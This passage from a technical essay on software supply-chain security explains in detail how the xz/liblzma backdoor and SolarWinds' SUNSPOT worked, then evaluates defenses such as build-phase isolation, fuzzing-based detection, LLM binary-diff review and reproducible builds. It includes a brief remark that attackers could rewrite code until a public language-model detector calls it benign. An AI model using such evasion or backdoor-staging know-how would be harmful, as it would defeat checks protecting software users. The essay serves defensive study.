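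In early March, users of Red Hat's distributions began to see Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, report errors in liblzma. The errors occurred because the backdoor's code relied on a wrong assumption about the program's stack layout. Jia Tan published a fake fix as a distraction, and a day later quietly replaced the files that contained the backdoor. In the commit message, Jia Tan wrote that the old files had been generated from random data and the new ones used a constant seed so that people could reproduce them. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

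On 5 March, the developers of systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, accepted a change that would have accidentally broken the attack. It stopped systemd's library from loading liblzma automatically. The researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that this made the attackers hurry. The evidence is thin, because xz 5.6.0 was already out when somebody proposed the change, though developers had mentioned the idea in January.

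Someone using the name "Hans Jansen", who had contributed an important patch in 2023, asked Debian to adopt xz 5.6.1, and Debian did so on 27 March. The next day, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same, and Andres Freund told Debian's security team about the backdoor.

Freund worked on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft and describes himself as "*not* a security researcher". In his public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he wrote that over several weeks he had noticed remote logins using a lot of processor time on Debian machines, and Valgrind reporting errors. A login attempt under a nonexistent user name took 0.3 seconds with a clean liblzma and 0.8 seconds with the backdoored version. He then recorded which instructions the processor executed with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two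 runs diverged.

Freund first suspected that Debian's package had been compromised, then found the same code in the project's own tarballs. The delay came from the backdoor's search through tables of function names in memory, and he might never have investigated if the attackers had made that search faster.

Datadog Security Labs lists Fedora 40 beta, Fedora's development version Rawhide, Kali, Arch and three development branches of Debian as distributions that packaged the backdoored releases. Information Security Buzz adds openSUSE. As far as anyone knows, Ubuntu and Amazon Linux had not adopted the backdoored releases. Arch's SSH server does not load liblzma, though, so the backdoor could not reach it. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

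Debian stopped its build machines and reinstalled them, in case the backdoor had spread there. Copies of the backdoored library also survived in ready-made Docker images, which package programs with everything they need to run. In August 2025, Binarly's *Persistent Risk* reported that such images were still public. According to Information Security Buzz, Binarly counted at least 12 Debian-based images, and more than 35 including images that others had built from them.

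### From test files into liblzma

A compression library needs damaged files to test how it handles them. The xz repository had a directory of such files long before Jia Tan arrived. According to a note there, many had been made by hand, byte by byte, so they had no better source than the files themselves. Reviewers therefore had little reason to expect to understand a new one. Jia Tan added a small "corrupt" file and a large "good" one, which together contained two scripts and an object file of machine code.

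These files did nothing until an altered build script, build-to-host.m4, activated them. The script was only in the release tarballs, which was not suspicious in itself, because maintainers often add generated build scripts to tarballs so that users don't have to generate them. The genuine script comes from Gnulib, a collection of code that many GNU programs share. Collin Funk compared the two versions after the disclosure, and the added lines were immediately obvious. Jia Tan had also raised the script's version number from 3 to 30, so the altered copy looked newer than the genuine one.

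Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) explains what happened when a packager built the library:

1. The packager ran the configure script. The altered code found the corrupt test file, swapped some of its byte values back, decompressed it and ran the result as a script.
2. This script extracted and decoded parts of the large test file, which gave a longer script, and ran that.
3. The longer script tested several conditions. If they held, it added lines in scattered places to the Makefile, the list of instructions for compiling the library.
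4. During compilation, these lines ran the longer script again. It now decrypted the object file from the large test file.
5. The script read one of xz's C files, changed a few lines on the way and passed the text directly to GCC. It merged the hidden object file with the result, which took the place of the normal compiled file.
6. The linker included this file in liblzma, and the script deleted its temporary files.

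The C file on disk never changed. The script also made GCC record the original file's name in the debugging information, so anyone who traced the compiled code back to its source would find the clean file.

The conditions in step 3 included 64-bit x86 Linux, GCC, the GNU linker and a build of a Debian or RPM package, the two most common package formats. Freund thinks the attackers probably added the packaging condition to hinder investigators. A suspicious user who downloaded the tarball and compiled it in the ordinary way would have got a library without the backdoor.

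Version 5.6.1 also included a way to update the attack. Its script searched the test directory for other files containing certain markers and would have run any script it found between them. The attackers could have added new test files instead of inventing another reason to replace the old ones.

### From liblzma into the SSH server

SSH is the usual way to log in to a Linux server remotely, and the server program of OpenSSH, its most common implementation, is called sshd. It does not use xz. But Debian, Fedora and some others modify sshd so that it tells systemd when it has started. They did this with a function from systemd's library, libsystemd, which in turn needed liblzma for unrelated work:

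```
sshd  →  libsystemd  →  liblzma, with the hidden object file
```

All the libraries in a process share its memory, so code in liblzma could change anything in sshd. But that code first had to run, and sshd never used liblzma to compress anything. The attackers solved this with ifunc, a feature of the GNU toolchain that lets a library contain several versions of a function, each for a different type of processor. A short function called a resolver selects one when the program starts. Hans Jansen's 2023 patch had introduced ifunc for xz's checksum functions, and the build script's changes made the resolver call code in the hidden object file.

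When sshd started, events happened in this order:

```
1. The loader puts sshd and its libraries into memory.
2. It runs liblzma's resolvers.                          The backdoor starts.
3. It fills in sshd's table of function addresses.       The backdoor changes one.
4. It makes the table read-only.
5. sshd begins its normal work.
```

Step 4 is meant to protect against attackers who corrupt a running program's memory. It requires the loader to look up every address before sshd does anything, which also makes the resolvers run early. The attackers' build script turned on early lookup for liblzma if it was off.

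At step 2, the table did not yet contain the address that the backdoor was designed to change. So the backdoor registered itself with a part of the loader that reports each function as the loader looks it up. When the loader reported a function called RSA_public_decrypt, the backdoor replaced that function's address with the address of its own code and removed the registration.

It did all this only if the program was /usr/sbin/sshd and it found no sign of a terminal or of certain debugging tools. When Freund first started sshd by hand, the slowdown disappeared. He brought it back by clearing the environment variables that a terminal session normally passes to a program.

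RSA_public_decrypt is a function in the cryptographic library OpenSSL. When a client tries to log in with an RSA key, sshd uses the function to check the client's signature. A client can present any key, and part of an RSA key is a very large number called the modulus. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's security site, the attackers' version of the function extracted hidden data from the modulus.

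According to the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, the backdoor checked a signature with its built-in public key and passed the attackers' command to the operating system only if the signature was valid. The signature also covered the server's own key, so someone who recorded a command sent to one server presumably could not reuse it on another. The command ran with full privileges before the login was complete. For everyone else, the backdoor called the genuine function and the login continued normally.

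Because of the signature, only the holder of the matching private key could use the backdoor, so defenders could not find affected servers by sending them a test command. Valsorda's preliminary analysis found only the ability to run commands. In April, Datadog Security Labs added that researchers believed the backdoor could also let the attackers bypass the login check.

### What a proof would have missed

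If somebody had proved all of xz's C code correct, the proof might have established that decompression always restores the original data, that the checksums are right and that the program never misuses memory. A proof checker run on the C files the day 5.6.1 came out would have accepted it. Jansen's patch would not have prevented this, because in the source the resolver only chooses between two functions that compute the same checksum. Applying the proof to the built library would have relied on the false assumption that the build compiles the verified files and adds nothing else.

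The attackers never changed OpenSSH's source or the sshd binary. A proof about sshd has to make assumptions about the functions sshd calls in other libraries, usually that each one meets its specification. But when sshd called RSA_public_decrypt, it reached the attackers' code. Verifying the genuine RSA_public_decrypt would not have helped, because it stayed in memory, unchanged and correct, and the backdoor used it to serve ordinary users. The false assumption was that other code in the process does not change the server's function addresses, and few people would have thought to include a compression library in the trusted computing base of an SSH server.

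| What the proof covers | After the attack |
|---|---|
| C source of xz | Still valid |
| C source of OpenSSH | Still valid |
| Machine code in the sshd file | Still valid |
| Machine code of the genuine RSA_public_decrypt | Still valid |
| All the machine code in the distributed liblzma | Fails |
| All the machine code in the running sshd process | Fails |

Verifying the sshd binary alone would have missed the backdoor, because the file was clean and the loader redirected the call in memory. A proof about selected functions in liblzma could still have held, because the hidden object file was added to the library and left most of its code unchanged. To rule out the backdoor, a proof would have had to account for every byte that the process could execute. The recent proof about a complete x86 program with its C library comes close to this, but nobody has done the same for sshd with all its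 libraries.

Checking the compiler would not have helped, because GCC was not compromised and diverse double-compiling would have reported a match. CompCert's theorem would also have held for the altered C file, and CompCert would have left the linker to add the object file. The attackers' script stopped if the compiler was not GCC, but they could easily have removed that condition. A build from the public repository would have been clean, so comparing it with a build from the tarball could have exposed the attack.

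### Keeping test files away from the compiler

In *Build Code is Still Code*, Pappas and Gazzillo (2026) argue that people should analyse build scripts as seriously as programs. These scripts can be large; the Linux kernel's build system has more than 200,000 lines.

They propose a rule called phase isolation, under which each phase of a build, such as configuring, compiling or testing, should have access only to the files it needs. A compiler, for example, does not need to open a damaged test file. Their prototype, Foreman, is 177 lines of Python. It notes each file's last-access timestamp, runs one phase, and checks which timestamps have changed. It then compares those files with the developer's list of forbidden files.

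Foreman checked xz against a single rule, that compilation may not access the test directory, and reported exactly the two files that contained the attack. The rule is not specific to this backdoor, and a developer could reasonably have written it beforehand.

But xz's configure phase also opens test files for legitimate reasons. Pappas and Gazzillo found that forbidding this as well would cause dozens of false alarms. If it is allowed, a malicious script could evade the check by copying the hidden data to another directory during configuration, so that compilation reads only the copy. Attackers could also hide the data in a file that compilation is supposed to read.

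Foreman monitors a real build, so it can detect an attack only if that build meets the attackers' conditions. If a developer had run it on an ordinary build of xz rather than a Debian or RPM package, Foreman would have reported nothing because the malicious script would have done nothing. Foreman also cannot yet distinguish reading from writing, which matters for attacks like the one on SolarWinds, where malware edited source files during the build. Foreman's designers plan to add this distinction and to run each phase in a sandbox that blocks forbidden access instead of reporting it afterwards. A malicious script could also reset file access times, a weakness the sandbox would remove. So far the designers have reported a test on only one attack, whose details they already knew.

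### Looking for new behaviour in each version

Another approach is to run every new version and check for suspicious behavior. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes a tool called Lily that does this for individual commits and whole releases. Lily uses fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. For each input, it records which kinds of system calls the program makes. System calls are requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program.

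Lily raises an alarm about an input only if both of these are true:

- The new version makes a combination of system calls that it never makes on a collection of ordinary inputs, which Lily has saved from earlier fuzzing.
- The old version does not make that combination on the same input.

In 2011, attackers replaced a release of the file server vsFTPd with one that gave a command line with full privileges to anyone whose user name contained ":)". When the fuzzer eventually tries such a name, the new version waits for a network connection and starts a command shell, which it never does for ordinary names. The old version does neither. Lily also identifies the code responsible, and for vsFTPd it narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven.

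The authors tested Lily on 13 programs with one backdoor each. Three of the backdoors came from real attacks, and researchers had created the other ten for testing. Each run lasted ten minutes, and the authors repeated every test 20 times:

| | Single commits | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on backdoored code that raised an alarm | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
| Runs on clean code that raised an alarm | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

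Requiring both conditions to hold greatly reduces false alarms. On clean releases, the comparison against ordinary inputs alone raised an alarm in 20% of runs, and the comparison against the old version alone did so in 58%. With both required, 43 false alarms remained, and 40 of them came from two releases of a sound library, both of which failed in every run. Repeating the test would not have cleared those releases, so a person would have had to look at the code.

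An attacker who knows about Lily can prepare for it, for example by first adding the trigger without any harmful action. The fuzzer may then save inputs that set off the trigger, and when the attacker later adds the harmful part, Lily treats the resulting behaviour on those inputs as ordinary. Kokkonis and colleagues simulated this by adding 100 such inputs to the saved collection, and detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode, which discards saved inputs that behave differently in the two versions, restored the original detection rates but raised false alarms to about 2.5% for commits and 18% for releases.

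Lily also has to reach the backdoor. In a sample of 337 commits, fuzzing reached about 32% of the changed lines on average, mostly because the code connecting the fuzzer to each program was old or incomplete. A fuzzer also has practically no chance of guessing a valid cryptographic signature.

The xz backdoor was not in the test set, and Lily would almost certainly have missed it because the trigger needed a signature. The attackers' script would probably also have stopped before adding the object file, since it required plain GCC and fuzzing usually requires a special compiler. Even in an infected sshd, the extra work at startup would have happened for every input, so Lily would have classified it as normal.

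Kokkonis and colleagues argue that hard-to-reach code may still draw a developer's attention, because coverage reports list the source lines that fuzzing never executed. This is a fair point for a backdoor in source code, but the code in xz's hidden object file had no source lines in the project for such a report to list.

Jia Tan had taken some precautions against fuzzing. In 2023, Jia Tan became xz's contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that regularly fuzzes important open-source projects, and had ifunc turned off in its test builds of xz. The stated reason was a known incompatibility between ifunc and one of the service's error detectors. The change may not have mattered much, because the script added the backdoor only to Debian and RPM packages.

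### Having a language model read the changes

A tool that compares finished binaries does not depend on how the extra code got in. Its difficulty is that machine code is hard to read and that every update changes many functions. Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models*, had language models do the reading. Their system works in four steps:

1. A conventional tool turns the old and new binaries into approximate C code and lists the functions that somebody added, removed or changed.
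2. A model describes each of these functions in ordinary language.
3. The model also rates how sensitive the function's behaviour is, for instance whether it opens network connections, reads passwords or overwrites files. A formula combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 10.
4. A model reads the descriptions of the five or ten highest-scoring functions and decides whether the update is malicious.

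The team took 98 pairs of consecutive versions from six open-source projects. For each pair they made one clean update and three infected ones, containing ransomware, a remote-control program or software for attacking other servers. GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI, performed best. It had a precision of 0.98, meaning that 98% of the updates it called malicious were malicious. Its recall was 0.64, meaning that it caught 64% of the 294 infected updates and missed more than 100.

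The precision is inflated because three quarters of the updates in the test were malicious. The two figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about four of the 98 clean updates, or 4%. Almost all real updates are clean. If one in 10,000 contained a backdoor, a tool with these error rates would raise about 600 false alarms for every backdoor it caught, and Lily's release check would raise about 500. Lily's reports are short, usually a few lines of code, so checking one may not take long.

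Udeshi and colleagues also tested their system on xz, comparing liblzma from version 5.4.7 with the backdoored 5.6.0. The two libraries differed in 79 functions, and both GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini ranked the malicious ones among the five most sensitive. GPT-5 identified one that briefly wrote to a calculated memory address, queried the processor and then restored the memory, and called this kind of behaviour "atypical for liblzma". It classified the update as malicious whether it was given its own descriptions or those of GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini also classified the update as malicious when given GPT-5's descriptions, but as benign when given its own.

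This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and GPT-5 may have learned about the xz backdoor from the many articles about it. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they would probably miss fewer infected updates. However, attackers can use the same models. Before releasing a backdoored library, they could test it on a public model and rewrite the suspicious functions until the model classified the update as benign.

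## Reproducible builds, tested against SolarWinds and xz

In December 2020, SolarWinds' customers learned that official updates to Orion, the company's network-management product, contained a backdoor. The attackers had put a program on a build server that replaced one source file just before the compiler read it and restored the original afterwards. They had not changed the source code in SolarWinds' repository.

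CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, calls this program SUNSPOT. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, it started whenever the server booted and then worked as follows:

1. Once a second, it searched the running processes for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft program that manages a build and starts the compiler.
2. When it found one, it read the process's command line from memory to see whether the build was for Orion.
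3. If so, it checked that a source file called InventoryManager.cs had the hash that the attackers expected.
4. It saved a copy of this file and put a version with the backdoor in its place.
5. The compiler translated the backdoored file along with the rest of Orion.
6. When MsBuild.exe exited, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the saved copy.

SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. A developer who opened InventoryManager.cs before or after the build would have seen the clean version. A proof that Orion's source was correct would still have been valid. The compiler was clean too, so diverse double-compiling would have found nothing wrong with it.

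The attackers took great care not to break the build, because SolarWinds' developers would have investigated an error. The hash check in step 3 kept SUNSPOT from overwriting a version of the file it was not designed for. The attackers' code also turned off compiler warnings for its own lines, so that none would appear in the build log. The attackers could also make SUNSPOT finish its current job before stopping. Killing it halfway could have left the wrong file in place.

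Unlike Thompson's implant, which had to copy itself into each new compiler, SUNSPOT stayed on the build server and could attack every build there. But if SolarWinds had edited InventoryManager.cs, SUNSPOT's hash check would have failed, and the attackers would have had to supply a new replacement file.

Someone could have caught SUNSPOT by building the same source on another machine and comparing the two results. This works only if two clean builds produce identical files, which they usually don't.

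### Why two clean builds differ

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy of the output. This definition comes from the Reproducible Builds project and appears in *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026). Holger Levsen has worked on reproducibility in Debian since 2014.

The practice is older than the project. In the 1990s Cygnus, a company that sold support for free software, made GCC and other GNU tools reproducible, though this became public only 25 years later. Developers who didn't know about this work went on to reintroduce some of the problems Cygnus had fixed. The Bitcoin project made its main program reproducible in 2011, so that people could check that nobody had altered it to steal their money. The developers of Tor Browser did the same in 2013 because they feared attacks on its users.

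*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2024) gives the causes of 422 documented reproducibility problems. Timestamps account for 30%, randomness for 17% and file paths for 16%. Randomness includes the order of files in an archive. An operating system may list the files in a directory in any order, so a build script that packs or links them in that order can produce different results on different machines.

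Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, calls such things unintentional inputs, because they affect the output although nobody meant them to. The Go team removed them from its toolchain one at a time:

| What varied | How it affected the output | What the Go team did |
|---|---|---|
| Current time | The archive recorded when the build wrote each file | Used a fixed time stored with the source |
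| Build directory | The binaries contained full file paths | Replaced them with paths that are the same everywhere |
| User account | The archive recorded the builder's user number | Cleared it |
| Parallel work | Tasks finished in a different order each time | Sorted the results before using them |
| Older compiler's libraries | Some library functions can give several correct answers | Copied those libraries into the new source |

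The last row is the least obvious. When a compiler sorts a list with two equally ranked items, the sorting library may put either one first. Both orders lead to a correct program, but a newer version of the library might order them differently, so the output would depend on which older Go compiler had built the new one. Go's developers noticed such problems because their build includes the bootstrap test, in which the second and third rebuilds of the compiler must be identical.

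Google rebuilds Go's toolchains every day and publishes the results. In the run of 19 January 2026, which Go (2026) records in detail, a program rebuilt a test version of Go 1.26 for 64-bit x86 Linux and compared it with the file on Go's download site. They matched, so both hashes began with the same 16 digits:

```
published file    16e98a4ecd3ee043
rebuilt file      16e98a4ecd3ee043
```

Suppose the archive had still recorded the current time. A rebuild on the next day might then have given this result, in which the second number is invented:

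```
published file    16e98a4ecd3ee043
rebuilt file      a93f07c25be1d864
```

Changing one bit of a file gives a completely different hash, so comparing the hashes of two builds doesn't show whether they differ by a timestamp or by a backdoor. The tool diffoscope can unpack both files and display the differences in readable form, but somebody still has to go through them. If clean builds differed every day, people would soon stop checking the differences.

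### Rebuilders

A rebuilder is an independent party that repeats a build and compares its output with the published binary. Debian's servers record the details of each build, such as tool versions, in a file. Levsen runs a rebuilder that uses this file to recreate the original environment, builds the package again and compares the result with the copy on Debian's download server. Rebuilderd, the software that manages this work, also supports Arch Linux, Fedora and Tails.

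Reproducibility protects nobody until someone rebuilds the software independently and compares the results. Before Go 1.21, people could reproduce Go's toolchains with a lot of effort, but Cox thinks probably no one did. If SolarWinds had made Orion's build perfectly reproducible but built it only once, on the infected server, its customers would have received the same backdoor.

The rebuilder should also be independent of whoever published the file. Drexel and colleagues complained that there were only a few test systems and that the Reproducible Builds project ran most of them. In May 2026, Levsen counted about five installations of rebuilderd for Arch, five or six for Debian and one for Fedora. He called for more and asked his audience whether they wanted to put all their trust in him.

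Even a few rebuilders can protect many people, because users only have to look up the results. Debian users can install a program that lists which of their packages nobody has reproduced. In Levsen's example, it listed 60 of 2,268 packages. But users have no established way to combine results from several rebuilders, which Levsen lists as future work.

Programs are best rebuilt soon after release, because the old tools and libraries may disappear. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project's report for July, summarises a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, by Denise Nanni, Julien Malka and colleagues. They tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had already reproduced once. Only 83% could still be built, mostly because dependencies were missing. Of those, 94% still gave identical files, or about 78% of the total. Debian avoids much of this problem by keeping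 an archive of all its packages since 2005, but smaller projects may not be able to afford one.

### Debian, NixOS and Go

New Debian packages first go into a branch called unstable and then move to testing, which eventually becomes the next release. On 10 May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The day before, Debian's software had started blocking new packages from testing if the rebuilder could not reproduce them, and new versions of existing packages if they were no longer reproducible.

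Maintainers can ask for an exception, as Paul Gevers of the release team explained in a follow-up message. The rule also doesn't yet apply to packages that were already in testing and have never been reproducible. These were the shares of packages that Levsen's rebuilder had reproduced by 9 May:

| Part of Debian | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| Testing, 64-bit x86 packages | 97.2% |
| Testing, packages that work on any processor | 98.3% |
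| Current stable release, 64-bit x86 packages | 95.6% |
| Security updates for the stable release, 64-bit x86 packages | 82.7% |

The next release, scheduled for 2027 according to BornHack's *reproduce.debian.net*, will therefore still contain some unreproducible packages. In a reply to the announcement, Levsen (2026) expected that making a whole release reproducible would take "a few more years".

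The remaining packages matter more than their number suggests, because an attacker who controls one of Debian's build servers has good reason to choose a package that has never been reproducible, where another mismatch would surprise nobody. In May, Debian's testing distribution had 512 such source packages for 64-bit x86. The low figure for security updates is also worrying because people install them quickly, though only 15 source packages accounted for it.

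NixOS is a Linux distribution that describes every build in a precise programming language, which makes old builds easier to repeat. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) reports a test, part of a larger study, that rebuilt the basic tools all other packages depend on, using 17 versions of the NixOS package collection from 2017 to 2023. xz was reproducible every time. In 12 of the versions, one or two of the other basic tools built successfully but could not be reproduced exactly. The compiler GCC was one of them from 2017 to 2021, so this check could not have been used on it in those years.

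Malka has since presented Lila, a system for decentralised monitoring of NixOS's reproducibility. Reproducible Builds also mentions in its April 2026 report that openSUSE's build service has gained support for checking reproducibility.

Go has an independent rebuilder called Source Spotter. *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) explains that Source Spotter's developer, who does not work for Google, wanted a check that would still work if Google published a backdoor. By the end of October 2025, Source Spotter had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains since Go 1.21.0, for every supported operating system and processor.

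To rebuild Go, the developer first needed an older Go compiler that was not a binary from Google. Go 1.4 was written in C, so he compiled it from source and used it to build newer versions step by step. He did this on two Linux distributions, with both GCC and Clang, and got the same final bytes every time. This resembles diverse double-compiling with several trusted compilers, and he considers it strong evidence against a compiler backdoor.

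Google signs the macOS version with a secret key that a rebuilder cannot have, so Source Spotter removes the signatures before it compares the files. The developer took the code for this from Google and at first could not tell whether it might also remove a backdoor, but he later learned enough about the format to trust the code. Source Spotter also revealed that Google had made a small mistake by building Go 1.21.0 for one type of ARM processor with a different setting from all later versions.

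A rebuilder checks the file it downloads, but a dishonest publisher could send one victim a different file. Go therefore records toolchain hashes in a public, append-only log. The go command rejects any toolchain whose hash is not in the log, so a special file for one victim would leave a public trace.

The same trick could work with the source. Google could publish a backdoored binary and clean source, but send Source Spotter the source with the backdoor. Source Spotter would then report a match. To guard against this, Source Spotter publishes the hashes of all the source archives it has used, so anyone can check their own copies against them.

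### What a rebuild would have shown

An independent rebuild would have exposed SUNSPOT if Orion's build was reproducible. A second machine would have compiled the clean InventoryManager.cs, and its output would have differed from the signed product. SUNSPOT's creators probably compiled it on 20 February 2020, about ten months before the public learned of the attack. Comparing the builds before each release could have stopped the first infected update.

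The maintainer of Rust in openSUSE disagrees. His essay *Reproducible Builds* argues that the attackers had compromised the build host, so the hosts would have reproduced the same compromised binary. That is true if the second build runs on the same server or another infected one. But CrowdStrike's analysis shows that the backdoor was inserted by SUNSPOT, a program on the build server, while the source in the repository stayed clean. A build on a machine without SUNSPOT would have produced a different binary.

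Keeping the second machine clean is hard. Orion's source is secret, so outsiders could not have rebuilt it, and SolarWinds would have had to do so itself or hire someone. An intruder who had taken over the company's network might have infected both machines, so a match is weaker evidence against tampering the more the two systems have in common. Cybersecurity Dive quotes an expert who recommends separate builds with "different security contexts", meaning in particular that each requires different credentials.

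SolarWinds has adopted a version of this idea. It describes a new build system that produces its software in several short-lived duplicate environments. According to Computer Weekly, the company uses the parallel builds as a basis for integrity checks and wants their output to be deterministic. Customers still have to trust that SolarWinds compares the builds and acts on the result.

Rebuilding the xz package would not have revealed the backdoor. Debian built the package from the release tarball that Jia Tan had prepared. A rebuilder would have started with the same tarball, run the same altered script and extracted the same hidden object file. Both libraries would have contained the backdoor and matched bit for bit, so Debian's new rule would have let the package into testing.

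Rebuilding accurately would even have helped the attackers, because a rebuilder recreates the original conditions as closely as possible, including the Debian packaging that their script looked for. An ordinary build of the tarball would not have contained the backdoor, but it would probably also have differed from Debian's build for harmless reasons, such as different compiler options.

### Building xz from the repository as well

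Jia Tan's altered script was in the tarball but not in the public repository. An obvious remedy is to build everything from the repository, and NixOS's developers usually do. GitHub, which hosts many such repositories, automatically generates snapshots of the source, and the developers build from those. To tamper with a snapshot, an attacker would have to break into GitHub, which is much harder than uploading an altered tarball. Malka, a NixOS developer, was surprised to find that NixOS had nevertheless distributed the malicious version of xz.

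The reason was a circular dependency. NixOS builds its basic tools in stages, and xz is one of the early ones:

```
xz from the repository    needs    autoconf, to generate the configure script
autoconf                  needs    the basic tools
the basic tools           need     xz, to unpack source archives
```

The tarball breaks this circle because it already contains a configure script, so xz can be built without autoconf.

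One proposal is for NixOS's developers to compare the tarball with the repository instead. But legitimate tarballs often differ from the repository too, so requiring the two to be identical would raise many false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, considers such differences a feature because they let him include ready-made manuals and scripts.

PostgreSQL's developers have made their tarballs reproducible, so anyone can generate the tarball from the repository and compare it with the official one. This keeps the convenience of tarballs but only helps with projects whose maintainers do the necessary work.

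Malka's own proposal needs no help from the maintainers. NixOS would build xz from the tarball as before and use it to build the basic tools. Autoconf would then be available, so NixOS could build xz again from the repository and compare the two libraries. Manuals and generated scripts may differ between the two sources as long as they don't affect the finished library.

He tried this three times:

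| Version of xz | Result |
|---|---|
| Clean version | Identical |
| Backdoored version, ordinary NixOS build | Identical |
| Backdoored version, after Malka set a variable used in RPM builds | Different |

The second result was correct, though it looks like a failure. NixOS builds did not meet the attackers' conditions, so even the library from the malicious tarball was clean. Malka had to set the variable by hand to activate the backdoor. The library from the tarball was then 258 kilobytes, and the one from the repository was 210. The larger library contained an extra function, _get_cpuid, which researchers already knew was part of the backdoor.

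The comparison works, but NixOS would not have discovered the backdoor with it in 2024. Malka admits this in a footnote and calls his title "a little bit catchy". The method would have been more useful to Debian, whose packages were the target. Debian would have had to build its package twice, with the same packaging but different sources, and both builds would have had to pass the script's checks for a normal Debian build.

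The method also assumes that the first xz cannot interfere with the second build. In principle it could, because the first xz unpacks the source of the tools that later build the second one, and it could change that source so that the two libraries match. Malka thinks such an attack would be extremely complex and that the assumption is reasonable.

An attacker who expects this comparison can put the altered script in the repository too. Both builds would then contain the backdoor and match. But the script would be in the project's public history, where any developer who looked could spot the added lines.

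Malka suggests making this comparison for every basic tool that NixOS builds from a maintainer's tarball, and blocking updates when the results differ. He has submitted code for the xz comparison as an example.

### Whether the benefit justifies the cost

The openSUSE maintainer's essay gives the strongest version of the case against reproducible builds, claiming that they have no effect on supply-chain security and take a great deal of time, energy and money. Developers have to remove every trivial source of variation and keep any from returning. Someone then has to build everything two or three times, on separate machines.

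To measure the benefit, he reviewed 78 attacks in the CNCF's catalogue. He found only three, or about 4%, that reproducible builds might have detected, and in each case he thought simpler measures would have worked, such as better protection of signing keys. By contrast, 30 of the attacks, or nearly 40%, added malicious code to the source, and a rebuild reproduces that code.

He also quotes Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, who argues that to check a binary by rebuilding it, you first have to produce a trusted binary of your own. You could then use that binary instead of the published one.

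Ormandy's argument is correct for a user who is willing to build everything from source, but hardly anyone is. With reproducible builds, a few rebuilders can do the work while millions of people keep downloading ready-made packages. A reply on the Reproducible Builds mailing list, *You don't need reproducible builds*, adds that Ormandy considers only companies that supply both the source and the binary. If such a company is dishonest, it can put the backdoor in the source. A Linux distribution mostly packages other people's programs, so a rebuilder can get the source from the original developers instead of trusting the distribution to supply it.

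The count of 78 attacks is harder to dismiss. A rebuild could have detected the SolarWinds attack, as Cannon (2026) also argues in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, but including it only raises the number of detectable attacks from three to four, or 5%. One can object that the count gives SolarWinds the same weight as a minor incident, and that it describes what attackers did when they had easier options. Still, the essay is right that reproducible builds would not have stopped most known attacks, and a project that has not protected its maintainers' accounts should probably do that first.

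The simpler measures also have gaps. The essay suggests a public log of everything a company signs, so that the company would notice if a thief used its key. This would not have caught SUNSPOT, because SolarWinds signed the infected updates itself and would have expected to see them in the log. Keeping build machines offline makes them harder to infect but does not reveal an existing infection.

Much of the work of making builds reproducible is already done, at least for Debian. Levsen counts 4,347 fixed bugs related to reproducibility, and the constant rebuilding has also revealed many packages that no longer built at all. Once a build is reproducible, checking it takes little computing time. Google's daily rebuild of Go in January took just over two hours on one virtual machine, though Source Spotter's developer found Go far easier to reproduce than a typical Debian package. Cannon points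 to another benefit that does not require identical files. Rebuilders need a record of the tools used in each build, and if one of those tools later turns out to be compromised, the record shows which packages it may have affected.

For verified code, the build is a larger part of the remaining risk, because a proof would have made many of the 30 attacks through the source harder. A matching rebuild covers every byte of the finished file, including the kind of boot and assembly code that the seL4 comparison leaves out, and it requires no new proofs. But it shows only that the toolchain turns this source into this file, and rebuilders who share a corrupt toolchain will all get the same corrupt result.

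## Poisoned packages with valid provenance, 2025 and 2026

Debian compiles packages on its own machines, from source that vetted packagers upload. JavaScript and Python programmers get most of their outside code from registries with looser rules, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone with an account can upload a package there, and the author may have built it on a laptop, as Nesbitt explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026). In 2025 and 2026, attackers published malicious versions of many hundreds of packages. Some came with valid provenance, a signed record that is supposed to help users check where a package came from.

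### What happens during an installation

A developer lists the packages a program needs, called its dependencies. Those packages have dependencies of their own, so installing one can bring in hundreds. Suppose a program uses 500 packages with separate maintainers, and each maintainer has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of an account. The chance that at least one loses control in a given year is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%.

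Developers often ask for a range of versions, so that they get bug fixes automatically. In this invented example, an attacker has just published zones 1.3.8:

```
calendar app     needs    dates, version 4.2 or any later 4.x
dates 4.2.0      needs    zones, version 1.3 or any later 1.x
npm has                   zones 1.3.7 (genuine), zones 1.3.8 (malicious)
npm installs              zones 1.3.8
```

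The calendar's developer may never have heard of zones. A lockfile, which records the exact version and hash of each package, would have kept the program on 1.3.7 until somebody updated it.

An npm package can also contain install scripts, which npm traditionally ran automatically when the package was installed. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling C code for the user's machine, but npm ran them for indirect dependencies too. *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that GitHub, which owns npm, called them the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem". A malicious script has the same access to the machine as the developer who ran the install command. It runs before the program starts, even if the program never uses the package.

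### The Shai-Hulud worms

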